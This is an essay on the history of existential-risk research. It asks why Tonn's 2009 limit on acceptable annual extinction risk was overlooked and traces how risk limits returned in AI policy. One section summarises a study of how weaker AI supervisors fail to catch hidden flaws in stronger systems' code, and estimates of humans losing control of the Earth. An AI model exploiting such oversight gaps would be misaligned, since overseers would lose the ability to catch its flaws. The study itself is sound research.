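In *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues collected 3,437 documents containing the phrase "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" and grouped them by how much their reference lists overlapped. They removed irrelevant documents, which left 1,105, and identified ten main clusters. Their "Foundations" cluster includes Tonn's 2013 paper with Stiefel and his 2018 paper on obligations to future generations. The works they consider most prominent are Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* that he edited with Milan Ćirković, and Ord's *The Precipice*.

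Jehn and colleagues sort the Foundations papers under headings that include classification, methods, specific risks, the long-term future and the history of the field, but not acceptable risk. They put Tonn's 2018 paper under "Longtermism and space settlement". They also say that Kent makes an argument similar to Bostrom's, that reducing existential risk should be a global priority. That is an odd summary of a paper mainly about how much risk a physics laboratory may impose on the world.

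Jehn and colleagues' search may also have missed relevant work, because it depends on two phrases that Bostrom helped to popularise. The abstract of Tonn's 2009 paper uses neither phrase, referring instead to the "acceptable risk of human extinction". Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that the literature relevant to these dangers is much larger than the literature that uses the phrases.

This evidence shows only that Bostrom's paper and two later surveys of the field leave out Tonn's limit, although both surveys cite other work by him. It doesn't include a full count of who has cited Tonn, and someone can absorb an idea without citing it. The surveys also cover existential risk in general, whereas technical papers on AI safety often don't mention extinction.

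### Where it found readers

Baum did the most to keep the futurists' work known. He founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011, and the institute later put his bibliography on its website. He and Tonn also edited a 2015 special issue of *Futures* together, so the two groups were in contact. Tonn therefore had a prominent ally, as Jehn and colleagues find that Baum is one of the two most published authors on catastrophic risk and that he dominates the Foundations cluster.

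*Futures* also began to publish work on AI. Its 2015 volume includes *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. Miles Brundage was then at Arizona State University and later worked on policy at OpenAI. His review discusses the book in connection with "responsible innovation", a field concerned with how society should steer new technology. That is closer to Tonn's interest in what a society may permit than most writing on AI risk was at the time.

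By 2020 the journal had published several papers that Beard and Torres consider important to the field's recent development, including a scheme from Cambridge for classifying catastrophes. It also published a self-updating bibliography of existential risk, which relies on volunteers and a machine-learning program to find relevant publications because there are too many for one person to sort (Shackelford 2020). The literature grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, according to Jehn and colleagues, so a paper from 2009 could easily be overlooked.

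People did not go to *Futures* to read about AI. Jehn and colleagues find that it is one of the most common outlets in their whole collection, but that only papers in the Foundations cluster appear there often. Papers on AI tend to appear in *AI & Society*. The Foundations and AI clusters do share many references, which Jehn and colleagues attribute to the early scholars' particular interest in advanced AI. So people writing about AI did read the general literature on extinction, but they mostly came to it through Bostrom and Ord.

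Even sympathetic readers seem to have valued Tonn for something other than his distinctive contribution, the limit on acceptable annual extinction risk. Baum's 2015 paper on the far future lists him, alongside Bostrom and Matheny, for his concern about later generations.

### Three waves

Beard and Torres divide existential risk studies into three "waves". Many scholars have moved from one wave to another, and no wave has replaced the one before, so Beard and Torres don't mean the waves as separate schools.

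The first began with Bostrom's 2002 paper. Scientists had previously warned about particular dangers, such as nuclear war, but Bostrom considered everything that might stop humanity from achieving its potential. Beard and Torres trace this approach to the total utilitarianism of his *Astronomical Waste* and to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Bostrom named four kinds of failure:

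- a "bang" is a relatively sudden extinction
- in a "crunch", people survive but never develop into something more than human
- in a "shriek", they do, but only in a narrow and undesirable form
- in a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value

A limit on the risk of human extinction would apply mainly to the first.

Tonn also hoped for space settlement and counted engineered descendants as human, so he could have agreed with much of the transhumanist outlook. He differed from Bostrom mainly in basing his case against extinction on duty.

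The second wave came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. It grew after 2009, the year of Tonn's paper. Its members first concentrated on global poverty, but some decided they could help more people by protecting the long-term future, since most people who will ever live may not have been born. They compare causes by how important, neglected and tractable each one is, which led many of them to work on AI. According to Beard and Torres, they thought their resources would achieve more there than in a crowded field such as climate change, though they did not necessarily consider AI the most likely cause of a catastrophe.

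During this wave, effective altruists also funded Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. They helped to found new centres, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. Beard and Torres estimate that a large portion of the field's scholars, perhaps a significant majority, are longtermist effective altruists.

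Third-wave researchers study how dangers interact and how vulnerable societies are to them. They object to the earlier habit of taking each hazard separately and tracing a simple path from cause to disaster, and many reject the aim of maximising future value. Beard and Torres give as an early example a 2014 paper by Baum and the earth-system modeller Itsuki Handoh, which proposes studying how far the global environment can change before humanity probably can't recover. Unlike Tonn's threshold for acceptable risk, this one describes how much change people could survive.

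Beard and Torres place themselves in the third wave, so they are not neutral judges of the first two. Their account still helps test explanations for this work's little influence, because Tonn and his colleagues had anticipated much of the third wave. In 2009, for example, Tonn and MacGregor described extinction as a chain of events in which each disaster leaves people less able to survive the next.

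An argument by the lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann, whom Beard and Torres quote at length, also applies to the special issue. She argues that researchers prefer "sexy" risks, which strike suddenly, involve impressive technology and fit within one discipline. They neglect "unsexy" risks, which build up slowly through ordinary behaviour and need several disciplines to understand. The 2009 scenarios included declining birth rates and gradual warming, which are unsexy in almost every respect.

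Third-wave researchers therefore had good reason to claim the special issue as a forerunner, and they published in the same journal. If the third wave's own historians still left the special issue out, hostility from utilitarians at Oxford cannot be the whole explanation.

### Did money decide it?

Funding can explain why some ideas spread, because it pays for posts, students and conferences, and the people in those posts then cite one another. Jehn and colleagues find that many of the most productive authors work at a few organisations and that about 60% of publications come from the United States and the United Kingdom. They say it is difficult for researchers elsewhere to start work in the field.

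In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised this concentration in *Democratising Risk*. They argued that the study of existential risk had become tied to transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong concern for the far future, a combination few people accept, and that the public should have more say over dangers that affect everyone. Jehn and colleagues cite them on the lack of gender diversity. About three-quarters of the authors covered by the 2025 review are men, including all ten of the most prolific. Kemp co-authored that review, so the two criticisms are not independent.

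Beard and Torres also raise the possibility that researchers have kept criticism to themselves for fear of losing money. They admit this is hard to verify. They point to allegations that Simon Knutsson collected but decline to say whether the allegations are true.

These criticisms show how a well-funded outlook could crowd out others, but none of them is about Tonn, an American professor who was hardly an outsider in the usual sense. Futures researchers also had their own literature to occupy them. In *A movement matured*, Daye (2023) analysed which works were cited together in 500 recent publications in the field, and found a strongly connected network with four clusters, one of which concerns the political and intellectual programme of futures studies itself. But a field that is well connected internally can still have links to others, and Baum provided one between Tonn and Bostrom.

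The growth of effective altruism was not inevitable. Bostrom suggested that the peace, environmental, and global justice and human rights movements might take up existential risk. Tonn began in environmental planning, and his work might have had more influence if environmentalists had funded research on existential risk, though this is speculation.

### AI, paywalls and vocabulary

An obvious explanation is that the 2009 special issue paid little attention to AI, so people looking for work on dangerous machines had little reason to read it. AI later became the largest subject in the literature that Jehn and colleagues reviewed, slightly ahead of climate change.

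The work didn't discuss AI. This probably explains why few people found its scenarios, but it explains less well why its limit on total extinction risk was neglected. Such a limit applies whatever the cause, and AI safety researchers have borrowed from sources unrelated to AI, such as Compton's limit for the atomic bomb.

Access may have mattered too. Baum added links to free copies of the works on his list wherever he could. Of the 13 works by Bostrom, 12 have links, although one leads only to a page about a book. None of the 11 by Tonn has a link, and neither does anything else from *Futures*. In 2011, a student or programmer without access to a university library could read nearly all of Bostrom's work on the list for free, but would probably have had to pay for Tonn's.

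There are two reasons not to give this too much weight. Leslie's eight entries have no links either, yet Beard and Torres name him as one of the most important contributors to the field's foundation. Beard and Torres don't mention Tonn's companion paper on mass extinction either, though it was probably free to read, since Baum links to a free copy of the paper printed immediately before it in the *Journal of Cosmology*.

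Differences in language and method are harder to measure but fit the evidence better. Beard and Torres, and Jehn and colleagues, both cite Tonn's 2013 paper with Stiefel, which uses Bostrom's term "existential risks" in its title and compares methods for estimating their probability. Researchers in the second wave wanted numerical estimates, from expert surveys or simple models, that people could update with new evidence. The 2009 scenarios were narratives without probabilities. Bostrom had also warned researchers about a "good-story bias", the tendency to take a gripping scenario more seriously than a dull but more likely one, and readers who remembered the warning might have been wary of the special issue. The 2013 paper may also have been cited because of its subject or because it appeared in a better-known journal, *Risk Analysis*.

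### No use for a limit

The best-supported explanation is that the effective altruists building the field were asking where their limited money would do the most good, not how much risk was acceptable. A limit that almost every danger exceeds does not rank projects, whereas the criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability are at least meant to. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that people might keep their total concern about risk roughly constant while moving a larger share of it to existential risk. That is a proposal about how to divide concern among risks, and a limit on acceptable risk has no obvious place in it.

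This would explain how later writers describe the work they do cite. Jehn and colleagues read Kent as arguing that extinction should be a priority and classify Tonn under the long-term future, and Baum had already grouped Tonn with people who care about distant generations. Each keeps the reasons to work on the problem and leaves out the question of what people may do to others. Third-wave writers rejected the second wave's values, but they too mainly wanted to understand and reduce dangers, so they had no more need for a limit on acceptable risk.

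The strictness of Tonn's figure probably reduced the work's influence further. A more moderate limit might have attracted readers who wanted a standard they could apply, though Kent's 10^-15 seems to have had little more influence.

A related explanation is that in 2009 nobody had to decide whether to permit a specific AI project, as physicists had with the atomic bomb and the particle collider. Superintelligent AI was a distant possibility in the 2000s, and the natural question was how much effort to put into preparing for it. Once companies began to say that they intended to build it and that it might kill everyone, outsiders had a reason to ask what gave those companies the right to take that risk.

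All of these explanations are partly conjecture. The citations show which works later authors used, but not why they left others out. Only those authors could say whether they had read Tonn and found the limit useless or had never heard of it. Unlike funding and paywalls, the mismatch of questions does explain why the idea of a limit returned when the circumstances changed.

### The Compton constant

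Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had earlier worked on extinction risk, including in 2005, when he and Bostrom found the flaw in the collider safety reports. In 2025, he and his MIT colleagues Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni published *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a paper on whether weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones.

They treated supervision as a contest and gave each side a score like a chess player's rating. In one game the supervisor looks for a hidden flaw in computer code, and in another it judges a debate. When the stronger system was 400 points ahead, the supervisor succeeded about 52% of the time in the debate but only 9% to 14% of the time in three other games. These rates fell further as the systems became stronger.

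The paper proposes that developers estimate a "Compton constant", the probability that a race to build AI with human-level abilities or better ends with people losing control of the Earth. Tegmark put it above 90%, about 300,000 times Compton's three in a million. But Compton's figure was a limit on the risk he would accept, while Tegmark's is an estimate of the actual risk. Losing control would not necessarily mean extinction, and success rates in four games are weak evidence for a probability for the whole world.

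The constant's name, after Compton, still points to the procedure Tegmark wants AI companies to follow, which is to calculate the danger in advance, as the bomb's designers did, and stop if it is too high. They would need a limit as well as an estimate.

### One in 100 million

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed that the risk of extinction from AI should be no more than about one in 100 million a year. He compares AI with nuclear power, where an operator must, before starting a reactor, satisfy a regulator that a meltdown is extremely unlikely. He thinks AI developers should have to provide similar evidence, and that the acceptable chance should be much lower because the harm would be much greater.

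This limit, like the FDA's one in a million, is a round number that someone judged strict but not absurd. The table compares it with three earlier limits, assuming a population of eight billion.

| Limit | Probability | Starting point | Expected deaths among people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compton | 3 in a million, for a single event | A wartime judgment | 24,000 |
| Russell | 10^-8 a year | Safety standards for nuclear power | 80 a year |
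| Kent | 10^-15 a year | Rules for nuclear waste | 8 × 10^-6 a year |
| Tonn | 10^-20 a year | Duties to later generations | 8 × 10^-11 a year |

For any one person, Russell's limit is a hundred times lower than the risk of death that HSE calls broadly acceptable. But it looks less strict across the whole population, because it allows an expected 80 deaths a year, and Kent guessed that most people would tolerate fewer than about ten certain deaths for the sake of a collider. If we also count 10^14 future lives, as the calculation behind Tonn's figure does, the expected loss is a million lives a year.

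Russell's limit is a trillion times looser than Tonn's, but a society that faced only natural dangers might be able to meet it, because it is about the same as the rate at which asteroids 10 kilometres across hit the Earth. The risk that people now fear from AI is far higher. If the chance that AI causes extinction within thirty years is 10%, the lower end of Geoffrey Hinton's guess, the annual risk is about 1 in 285, or 350,000 times Russell's limit.

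Some people who worry about AI would not accept a limit this low. The highest risks that Bostrom is willing to accept in his 2026 paper on superintelligence are tens of millions of times greater.

### Leaving the number to companies

Other researchers have focused on how to use a limit. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguish between a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood of a given harm, and a capability threshold, which limits what a model may be able to do before its developer has to add safeguards. For example, a company might require stricter security once a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon.

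"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" (2024) argues that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but should rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. This partly answers the objection that nobody could check whether a project met Tonn's limit. A laboratory can test whether a model gives dangerous instructions, though it can't measure a one-in-100-million chance of extinction. But somebody still has to estimate how much risk the chosen capabilities represent, and that estimate is just as unreliable.

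The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a similar idea. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to decide in advance what would make a serious risk acceptable, and to justify their criteria. They have to define measurable levels of risk, usually in terms of what a model can do, and allow a margin of safety. If the risk from a model is not acceptable, they must reduce it before they go ahead with developing or releasing the model. Loss of control over AI is one of four risks that every signatory has to consider.

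The code does not set a maximum probability of extinction, or of anything else. Each company proposes its own criteria, which the EU's AI Office can examine, so two companies could accept very different risks on everyone's behalf. Layfield responded to a similar gap in the rules for nuclear power by recommending that the regulator publish its own figures.
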